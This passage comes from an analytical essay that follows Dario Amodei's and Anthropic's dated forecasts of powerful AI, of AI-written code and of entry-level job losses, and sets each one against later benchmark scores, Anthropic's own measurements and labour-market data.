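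Amodei was more specific about programming, where he cited SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems that professional engineers had to solve. He said the best models solved 3% or 4% of the problems at the beginning of 2024, and Anthropic's newest model solved about 50% ten months later. He thought the figure would "probably be at 90%" in another year, perhaps sooner, and later in the conversation he said it would be at least 90% in ten months.

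The 2024 trend can't be extended in a straight line, because the score would have passed 100% before the end of 2025. Amodei said that progress on the test was following an S-curve and would soon slow. It slowed more than he expected. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on the standard version of the test, which was among the best results at the time.

He made a similar guess about operating a computer. Claude scored 14% or 22% on a test of this skill, depending on the conditions. He put the human level at 80% or 90% and expected models to do it "very, very reliably" within a year. Opus 4.5 scored about 66% on OSWorld, a widely used test of this kind. In both cases models improved enormously but didn't reach the level he expected by the date he gave. These are only two tests, but they fit his expectation of a mild delay better than they fit the straight line.

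The third assumption, that progress would continue at the same pace, depends partly on money. Amodei estimated that the leading companies were each spending $1 billion to train a model, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025, possibly more than $10 billion in 2026, and an attempt to build $100 billion clusters of chips by 2027. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in three years means multiplying spending by about 4.6 every year. He thought companies would do it, but they can't sustain that growth for long, so if $100 billion weren't enough, further progress would have to come more from better methods.

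He named several other things that could break the trend:

- Developers might run out of good data, since much of the text on the internet is repetitive or written to attract search engines. He expected them to get around this by having models generate data or learn from their own reasoning, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself.
- They might not be able to build computing clusters as large as they wanted.
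- A war or blockade could cut off Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips.
- Models might simply stop improving for reasons nobody understands, and a new design or training method might be needed to get them going again.

Amodei would have bet against most of these, because he had watched earlier objections fail. Critics had said that language models would learn grammar but not meaning, then that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph, and most recently that they couldn't reason. Each time, researchers found a way around the problem or a bigger model solved it. He told Fridman that he had "seen the movie enough times" to believe that scaling would probably continue, but admitted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would be like the last ten.

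This record is good evidence that AI will keep improving, but much weaker evidence for a particular year. To reach powerful AI by 2027, developers have to overcome every remaining obstacle within about three years. If one of them, such as getting models to work reliably for weeks at a time, takes five years, the date will be wrong even if Amodei is right that scaling works.

### A higher standard at nearly the same date

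Amodei's August 2023 estimate of "two or three years" for AI that could converse like an educated person implied a midpoint of February 2026. His November 2024 estimate of "2026 or 2027" implied a midpoint of the start of January 2027. The midpoint moved 11 months later over a period of 15 months, which would be a slide rate of about 0.7 if both estimates were about the same thing.

Amodei's 2023 claim was about much less capable AI, so the later date doesn't show that he had pushed back his first forecast. He may even have become more optimistic, since in 2023 he had not been ready to give a date for anything more capable.

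The safety levels allow a slightly better comparison, because powerful AI would almost certainly count as ASL-4. In April 2024 Amodei said ASL-4 could come between 2025 and 2028. His November estimate of 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI, which is at least as hard to build, has the same midpoint, the start of January 2027. But the April range covered the years in which he thought ASL-4 could happen, while the November range came from extrapolating a trend he only partly believed in. For powerful AI itself, his statements of October and November 2024 are the earliest fair baseline for later forecasts, and neither includes a probability.

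## January to April 2025: from "could" to "we expect"

Between January and April 2025, Amodei and Anthropic made at least nine dated claims about very capable AI. Almost all were for 2026 or 2027, the years Amodei had given in November 2024. The hedges varied much more than the dates, from "possibly" to "will likely".

Amodei had been cautious in late 2024. He told Bloomberg that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 at the earliest, though that was not necessarily the most likely time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said he could describe a scenario in which something blocked it for 100 years, but he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade", which implies only that he put the chance above 50%.

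### January: "will likely" and "I don't know"

On 6 January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, US deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. They wrote that by 2027 the leading developers' AI "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" across most fields of science and engineering. In October 2024, Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026.

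The AI in the opinion piece also sounds more capable than the one in Amodei's essay. His definition of powerful AI there includes tasks that last hours, days or weeks, while he and Pottinger wrote in the opinion piece of tasks that would take people "months or years", such as curing diseases. The two descriptions may still fit the same system, because Amodei expects powerful AI to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it would do 10 to 100 weeks of human work in a week.

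Two weeks later, on 21 January, Amodei sounded less sure when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) quotes him as saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027" about when AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. He thought it plausible that it would take longer, but not "a whole bunch longer".

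Someone who thought the chance was about 65% could honestly have made both statements. But someone who read only the opinion piece would have got a firmer forecast than someone who heard only the interview.

Journalists summarised the Davos interview as a forecast of "two to three years", or January 2027 to January 2028. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* reproduces an Ars Technica report that used this phrase, but the phrase doesn't appear in the quoted parts of Amodei's answer. Amodei also spoke to CNBC at Davos, and Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions* paraphrases that interview with the same range, hedged with "could".

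The Express Tribune and Slashdot quoted the same answer, in which Amodei said he didn't know, but their headlines gave different dates. The Express Tribune wrote that AI would pass humans in most tasks "by 2027", and Slashdot wrote that this would happen "Shortly After 2027". Fortune later wrote that he stood out for believing AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, and did not mention his doubt.

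A third remark from that month falls between the other two. Lifeboat Foundation's *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead* (2025) quotes him as saying at an event that his "guess is that by 2026 or 2027" AI will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. A guess is usually what a speaker thinks most likely, but by calling it a guess, the speaker also warns listeners not to rely on it.

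These remarks set a different standard from the Nobel Prize one. An AI could be better at physics than 99% of people and still know less than many physics graduates, since far fewer than 1% of people have a physics degree. Amodei used "country of geniuses" for both standards, so he seems to have treated them as the same.

### "Most likely to happen in 2026-2027"

Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* at the end of January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at a lower reported cost. He wrote that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it "is most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

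That phrase can mean either that arrival in those two years is more likely than not, or that it is more likely then than in any other two years. If there is a 35% chance of arrival in 2026 or 2027, a 30% chance in 2028 or 2029, and a 35% chance that it comes later or never, only the second reading is true.

Amodei said DeepSeek's low costs were not a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, because his calculations had always assumed that training would get cheaper at about this rate. He didn't publish the calculations, but he gave some of the numbers. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also wrote that a tenfold increase in training might raise a model from an undergraduate's skill to a PhD's.

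The spending forecasts he had made in November imply growth of about 4.6 times a year. Multiplying that by the fourfold saving gives growth of about 18 times a year, or roughly one and a quarter of those undergraduate-to-PhD steps. By the end of 2027, nearly three years later, models would be between three and four steps ahead. That would be a huge improvement, but like the curve he had described to Fridman, it doesn't point to a particular year.

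Amodei had also seen results from a newer training method, which used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. He wrote that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. The gains were largest in mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks where a computer can check the answer, so they were weaker evidence that AI would meet the rest of his definition, such as writing extremely good novels.

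This may be why his wording became firmer over the winter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports him saying that over the previous three to six months he had become "more confident" that AI was heading for this level. But that doesn't necessarily mean he had become more confident that it would get there by 2027.

### A latest date

In February, Anthropic issued a statement about the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris. The company predicted that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

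The second half was new, since a few months earlier Amodei had only bet on powerful AI arriving this decade. On Kent's scale, "almost certain" means a probability of about 93%.

A forecast that powerful AI will arrive by a certain date doesn't determine how likely it is to arrive in each earlier year. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 93% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2030 and no chance before 2026. If it spread the 93% evenly over the five years, the chance by the end of 2027 would be 37%. If it instead thought that powerful AI, having not yet arrived, had the same chance of arriving each year, that yearly chance would be about 41%, and the chance by the end of 2027 would be 65%. "Possibly" fits 37% better, but it doesn't clearly rule out 65%.

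A month later, Anthropic moved its latest date for powerful AI almost two years earlier. In its submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), dated 6 March 2025, it wrote that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, whereas the Paris statement had allowed for powerful AI to arrive as late as the end of 2030. The new sentence also contained no hedge, and the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey took "will" to mean a 100% probability.

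Anthropic was more careful in the submission's conclusion, where the sentence became "We believe that extremely powerful AI technology will be developed during this Administration". It also changed "powerful" to "extremely powerful". Neither sentence mentions the "powerful AI systems" that the submission defines, so Anthropic could argue that it meant something broader. But the first sentence comes just before the definition, so most readers would assume it was about those systems.

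In April, Amodei wrote as though he had more time. He argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers needed to learn to see what happens inside AI models before the models become too powerful. He said he would bet strongly that they could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models "within 5-10 years", or between April 2030 and April 2035, but he worried that "we might not have even this much time".

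If powerful AI was almost certain to arrive by the end of 2030, "might not" was an understatement, because that date is only eight months into his range. He also wrote that a lead of one or two years over China, part of which could be spent on safety, might decide whether the method was ready. But if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, a two-year wait would end by 2029, before his range began. The wait would help only if powerful AI came after 2027 or the research went faster than he estimated.

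Amodei wanted to speed up the research, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The essay is therefore only weak evidence that he privately expected a later date. But it does show that two months after the February statement, he wasn't consistently expressing the same near-certainty.

### The filing and the web post

The largest mismatch is between Anthropic's submission to OSTP and the website post introducing it, which describe the same forecast differently.

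| | The filing | The web post |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "we anticipate" that it "could emerge" | "we expect" that it "will emerge" |
| Kind of date | "as soon as" | No such words |
| Date | "late 2026 or 2027" | "late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Basis for the date | "current research trajectories" | Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* |

In the filing, Anthropic gave an earliest date. It anticipated only that powerful AI "could" emerge, which is a weaker claim than "we anticipate" suggests. The choice of "could" looks deliberate, because Anthropic used stronger words elsewhere in the document, as when it wrote that 2025 "will likely mark the beginning" of more visible economic effects from AI.

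In the web post, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." This is a forecast of when powerful AI will probably arrive, and its range ends much earlier than the filing's. If "late 2026" starts in October and "early 2027" ends in April, the web post's range covers seven months, compared with 15 for the filing's. Powerful AI that arrived in November 2027 would be within the filing's range but at least six months after the end of the web post's.

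Anthropic introduced the forecast with the words "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", but he hadn't written it. His essay gives 2026 only as an early possibility and never names early 2027 as an arrival date. In the filing, Anthropic cited the essay more accurately, as a place to read about the developments and their implications.

In the web post, Anthropic also cited large improvements in the ability and autonomy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (its new model), Claude Code (its programming tool) and other companies' systems. It said these improvements supported the idea that powerful AI "will arrive soon". But "soon" covers 2029 as well as early 2027, so this evidence doesn't explain why the post was so much more specific than the filing.

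The post may have been closer to what some of Anthropic's leaders believed. Its writer may instead have dropped the hedge while summarising in a hurry, but the first explanation has better support. Within days, the co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners would be built "in late 2026, or early 2027". He used the post's narrower dates, and his only hedge was to call the idea a "notion". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes this answer along with Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" in 2025 about the speed of AI progress.

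Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but took Clark more seriously because of Clark's long-running newsletter. Those motives can't fully explain why the two texts differ, because Anthropic put the weaker forecast in the document meant for the government and the stronger one on its public website. A company that only wanted attention would also have been safer giving a vague date, since anyone can check one that is less than two years away.

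In an online discussion of the prediction, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic's submitted text said "could emerge as soon as", while the blog post said "will emerge". The commenter also noticed that the Paris statement was much weaker and that its 2030 date fell after the end of the administration.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt quotes the web post's sentence as though it came from the recommendations themselves. He does notice that Anthropic's language varied. To him, "we expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, and "could" like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He also reports that Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the early-2027 forecast.

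In a list of predictions about superintelligence, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood writes that Amodei "expects" it "as early as 2026". This wording combines a word for what is probable with an earliest date. Lockwood then calls this "effectively the same thing" as Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic does not appear to have explained or corrected the mismatch. The sentence, including its credit to Amodei's essay, was still in the web post on 28 November 2026. Amodei has described the essay more accurately. In April 2025 he wrote that, as he had said elsewhere, a country of geniuses "could" exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". In January 2026 he again paired an early date with the warning that powerful AI "could also be considerably further out"; skybrian quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*. Neither statement mentions the web post. In a later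 post, Anthropic used "we expect" again, but about "transformative AI systems" arriving by 2028.

### What probabilities the words allow

The table gives a rough range of probabilities that an honest speaker could have had in mind for each claim. "Could" and "possibly" start at 5%, about the lowest chance worth mentioning. They stop at 60%, because a speaker more confident than that would be hiding it by saying "could". The ranges for "expect" and "almost certainly" roughly follow Kent's scale, and "likely" gets the same range as "expect".

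| Statement in 2025 | Wording | Deadline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Pottinger, 6 January | "will likely" | End of 2027 | 60–90% |
| Amodei at Davos, 21 January | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" | End of 2027 | 20–70% |
| Amodei on DeepSeek, January | "most likely to happen" | End of 2027 | 30–90% |
| Anthropic on the Paris summit, February | "Possibly" | End of 2027 | 5–60% |
| The same statement | "almost certainly" | End of 2030 | 90–99% |
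| Anthropic's filing, 6 March | "could emerge as soon as" | End of 2027 | 5–60% |
| The filing's introduction | "will be built" | 20 January 2029 | 90–100% |
| The filing's conclusion | "We believe" it "will be developed" | 20 January 2029 | 65–95% |
| Anthropic's web post, March | "we expect" | End of April 2027 | 60–90% |
| Amodei on interpretability, April | "could have" it "as soon as" | End of 2027 | 5–60% |

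The first row uses a generous reading of Amodei and Pottinger's "by 2027". Strictly, the phrase means before 2027 begins, which would make their claim the boldest of all.

The six claims with a deadline at the end of 2027 are all compatible with a probability of 60%, so they could just about come from one forecast. The web post is harder to reconcile with them because it implies a probability of at least 60% by the end of April. Someone who believed that would normally give a higher figure for the end of December, since powerful AI could also arrive in the eight months between. At 75% or 80%, "possibly" and "could" would be misleading, and "I don't know if it'll be 2027" would be barely defensible.

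Two invented forecasts show how far apart the claims are:

| Powerful AI exists by | Cautious forecast | Confident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 15% | 45% |
| End of April 2027 | 25% | 65% |
| End of 2027 | 50% | 80% |
| 20 January 2029 | 75% | 93% |
| End of 2030 | 93% | 98% |

The cautious forecast fits seven of the ten claims, all but the opinion piece with Pottinger, the web post and the flat statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". The confident forecast fits those three, but it doesn't fit the Davos interview or any of the claims that use "could" or "possibly". Only the DeepSeek essay, the 2030 date from Paris and the filing's conclusion fit both forecasts. A single forecast fits all ten claims only if the chance that powerful AI has arrived is exactly 60% by the end of April 2027 and still exactly 60% by the end of December, which would mean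 it had no chance of arriving in the eight months between.

Averaging the claims wouldn't help either. Some give an earliest date, some a probable date and some a latest date, so the average wouldn't represent what anyone believed. The claims also come from different sources. Amodei wrote one text with a former government official, Anthropic issued others as a company, and Clark may have been more confident than Amodei. The AI being forecast varies too. Some claims compare it to a Nobel Prize winner, some describe it as better than almost all humans, and some refer to "powerful AI technology" without defining it.

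Amodei named 2026 or 2027 in both November 2024 and April 2025, so his slide rate over those five months was 0. The slide rate doesn't measure changes in the wording around the date, which had gone from "totally unscientific" to "will likely" and back to "could".

The choice between the two forecasts affects how much a missed date would prove. The cautious forecast gave a 75% chance that powerful AI would not exist at the end of April 2027, and the confident one gave 35%. A miss would therefore favour the cautious forecast by about 2 to 1, and someone who had held that forecast all along would have little to explain. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of around 50% by early 2027, which is twice the cautious forecast's 25% but below the range that "we expect" normally covers.

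## The forecasts about coding and jobs that came due first

While Amodei was naming 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI, he also made narrower dated forecasts about how much code AI would write, how much of a software engineer's work it would do, and what would happen to entry-level office jobs. Some of those dates have passed.

| Date of statement | What would happen | Hedge | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
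| 10 March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | "I think we'll be there" | June to September 2025 |
| 10 March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | "may" | March 2026 |
| Reported 28 May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | "could" | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| January 2026, at Davos | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | "might" | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| 26 January 2026 | AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | "will" | January 2027 to January 2031 |

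### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, asked whether AI would let people do far more or leave everyone on the sofa living on a basic income. Using programming as his example, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code".

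He presented the 90% claim as probable and the twelve-month claim only as possible. He also said programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they had to do these parts, but he thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well.

*Claim Chowder* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, shows that Business Insider quoted both claims accurately. But Business Insider opened with the twelve-month claim and wrote that AI, "and not software developers", could be writing all the code in a year.

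Amodei gave no probability for either claim, but a few minutes earlier he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. That figure fits a cautious reading of Anthropic's statements that spring better than a confident one.

### Whose code, and which code

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He introduced the claim with "What we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but "the code" sounds like everyone's code.

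If he meant everybody's code, he was badly wrong. After the six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is rough evidence, but the gap between the prediction and these estimates is large.

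Amodei defended the claim as true of Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly." News articles reported the 90% without this qualification.

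Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so his figures are informed estimates, and they depend heavily on what counts as code. Merged code is code that engineers have added to a shared codebase.

| Code counted | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Who estimated it |
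|---|---|---|
| Code in use worldwide | 20–25% | Claude |
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% | Greenblatt |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Greenblatt |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Greenblatt |

Greenblatt thought most people would understand the prediction to mean merged code, and by that standard it had failed. He expected it to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

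Greenblatt also tried to estimate how large the mistake was. If Amodei's median was four and a half months, the middle of his range, he might have given the prediction a 65% chance of coming true within six months and a 35% chance of failing. Greenblatt had expected it to fail, and he guessed that he would have scored a little over one bit better than Amodei, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened.

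He was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" and never clearly took it back. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, though he did trust precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents. He also thought that people often misread Amodei, for example by dropping the "may" from the twelve-month claim.

### Lines of code and useful output

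Even a correct figure of 90% wouldn't show how much AI was helping. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines of code a week. Claude's share is 90% if she now writes 100 lines and Claude writes 900, and also if she still writes 1,000 and Claude writes 9,000. In the first case she produces as much code as before and saves some typing, while in the second she produces ten times as much.

Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and would have been surprised if productivity rose less than fourfold.

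The estimates from inside Anthropic in 2025 were much lower than either. According to Redwood Research, employees reported that Claude was speeding them up by 20% to 40%, even though it was probably already writing most of the merged code. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the total speed-up from coding models was 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, when the 90% prediction was coming due.

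In the same interview, Amodei said the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion". He laid out a series of harder ones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that engineers do today, and they move on to higher-level work such as managing the AI.
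5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He expected all of these steps to happen but gave no date for the last one. The list is a fair reply to anyone who took the March 2025 remark as a forecast of mass layoffs, since he had said at the time that programmers would still have work to do. It doesn't address Greenblatt's test, which covered only the first step.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

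By January 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving even higher figures. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he hadn't written any code by hand for more than two months, and that "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company was AI-generated, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic published a measured figure on 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In a footnote, they explained that the company's leaders had been saying "90% or more" because they included scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had pointed out the same difference in October.

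Fourteen months after Amodei's prediction, Anthropic could show that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code by the stricter count, but not 90%. The true share may well have been higher, because Anthropic's method for tracing code to Claude misses some of it, and the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically. The company also reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers had typed 20% of that by hand, they would each have been typing 1.6 times as much as before they had Claude, which is hard to believe when some of them say they no longer write code.

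The prediction therefore came true for Anthropic's merged code several months late, if one allows for the undercount. The twelve-month claim did better than many people expected. Daring Fireball's author had put it in his calendar in 2025, suspecting he would laugh at it a year later. In March 2026 he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly been too facile. AI was not writing essentially all the world's code by then, but it was close to doing so at Anthropic, and Amodei had said only that it "may".

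Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

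Four times is still far more than the 15% to 20% Amodei had given a month earlier. Part of the difference may come from the newer model, but the two figures also measure different things. Building an AI model involves waiting for chips and training runs, and faster staff can't shorten those waits. If people do 22% of the work four times as fast and the other 78% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only about 20% faster.

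### Most or all of a software engineer's job

In January 2026, Amodei made a forecast about the third and fourth steps on his list during a Davos panel with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said, "I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from when the model does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". He based this partly on engineers at Anthropic who had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote.

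About a month later, he gave Patel a longer forecast for what sounds like the same thing. Setting aside disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan, he said of end-to-end coding, "I think we'll be there in one or two years." The midpoint of his range moved back ten months, from October 2026 to August 2027. He had probably changed his mind by less than that, because he said "might" at Davos, which makes that range closer to an earliest date. He had also said "most, maybe all" at Davos, and "most" should come sooner.

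Anthropic's data from May 2026, two months before the Davos window opened, support "most" for its own engineers:

- On the most open-ended coding tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude did the grading, and counted a session as a success only if the user didn't have to correct anything.
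- When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. It found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.
- Many of the staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was now about as good.

They don't support "all". Favaro and Clark wrote that people still supplied the goals, and that Claude was much worse than people at choosing them. People also still reviewed the code, and Claude was producing so much that review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic had given some of the reviewing to Claude too. In a test on old code, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of the Claude website.

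In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, examined how people were using Claude across the economy. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, he found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handled every task. So, at least as of July, Claude was not doing "all" of the work of software engineers in general.

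As of early December 2026, more than ten months of the forecast period have passed, and it ends in January. "Most" is probably right for Anthropic but much less certain for the industry, because Amodei was talking about work that models actually do, and companies take time to hand that work over. He told Patel that large companies were adopting Claude Code many months later than start-ups because their lawyers and security staff had to approve it first.

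Others at Anthropic went further. In February, Fortune ran a headline saying software engineers could "go extinct this year", and Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, attributed the idea to Claude Code's creator. According to the article, the job title could be gone by the end of 2026. Amodei's Davos forecast doesn't imply this, because on his list engineers still have jobs even after AI has taken over everything they do today.

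### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs comes from an interview with the news site Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, reported his forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". This is the reporters' paraphrase, so "could" may not have been his hedge, and he may not have given both effects the same deadline. In the parts Axios quoted, he imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

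The implied window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked Amodei whether he now thought it would take longer. He said he had about the same view, adding, "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that." Nearly eight months had passed, but he was clearly counting from the original statement, so the window did not change.

Days later, he repeated the forecast with the same horizon but did not tie it to 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his essay of 26 January, in which he wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". Counted from that date, the implied window became January 2027 to January 2031. The whole window had moved eight months later in eight months, a slide rate of 1.

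The later date may not mean much. Amodei had just said at Davos that he was keeping the original window, so in the essay he was probably repeating a familiar phrase without recalculating the dates. Read literally, though, the essay's forecast can't be checked until 2031, while the one in the 2025 interview can be checked in 2030.

The wording also changed from "could" to "will", which is firmer, and from "wipe out" to "disrupt", which is weaker because it includes jobs that still exist but involve completely different work. Near the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nothing in the essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with "will". Fortune (2026) reported him as predicting that half of these jobs "will be eliminated", which combines the firmer verb from 2026 with the harsher outcome from 2025.

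At Davos, Amodei also explained why his forecast for job losses allowed up to five years, even though he thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two. He said employers take time to replace people, and workers can move into new kinds of work, as they did when machines took over farming. He worried that AI would eventually improve too fast for workers to keep up.

### The evidence on jobs so far

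McCrory published his analysis in July 2026, about two months into the original forecast window. He found no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, far below 10%, and it had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers.

This makes the early part of the range look wrong, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which allows four more years. McCrory also wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If he is right, the whole rise to 10–20% would have to happen between July 2027 and May 2030.

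Lost entry-level jobs may not show up in unemployment figures, though. If companies simply stop hiring beginners, nobody gets laid off, and a graduate who never finds a first job in accounting doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. McCrory did find that companies had become slower to hire young people for the jobs most exposed to AI.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have tracked this with data from the payroll company ADP. Fortune (2026) reported in June that employment in the affected group of young workers was falling by about 0.3% a month on average, though the monthly figures were noisy. Employment among people of the same age in the least exposed jobs was growing by 2% a year.

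A fall of 0.3% a month removes about a sixth of the jobs in five years. The decline is in the direction Amodei predicted, but to match his forecast of half, it would have to be about 1.15% a month, almost four times as fast.

Amodei's predictions about jobs also shifted during 2026. In May, he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase total demand for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a change of narrative. In June, Amodei again warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

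Amodei had made both arguments in March 2025, in the same answer as the 90% prediction. He said people would become more productive as long as part of the job still required them, and that AI would then learn to do that part too. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different periods, but he has never given a date for the end of the first.

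## An outside test of the early-2027 date

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but it didn't specify which jobs the AI would be able to do or give a probability. Ryan Greenblatt tried to supply both in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, and put the chance that the forecast would come true at about 6%.

### Three conditions and a deadline

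Greenblatt started from Amodei's definition of powerful AI and asked what work such a system could take over. He concluded that it would have to be able to do three things:

1. Carry out all or virtually all AI research and development, without human help and at least about as fast as people would.
2. Carry out virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most fields, once it has the background it needs.
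3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take on perhaps a quarter of that work in America.

These conditions are about what AI could do, so slow adoption by employers or strict regulation wouldn't make the forecast wrong. A company could meet them in secret, though Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon afterwards.

He took "early 2027" to mean January to April, then allowed two more months. If AI obviously can't do any of the three things at the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as clearly false. The result could also be mixed, for example if AI has by then automated AI research but not most office work. He thought the automation of AI research was the easiest condition to check, because the companies' own staff would know.

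Greenblatt had to guess more about the probability Anthropic gave to early 2027. He assumed 50%, because Anthropic's wording had ranged from "could" to "we expect". He read the line that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" as implying perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029, and noted that someone could believe that and still give early 2027 only a 25% chance.

His own 6% estimate already included some deference to people with very early dates, including Amodei. He still thought that powerful AI, or something more capable, would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

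### The path the date required

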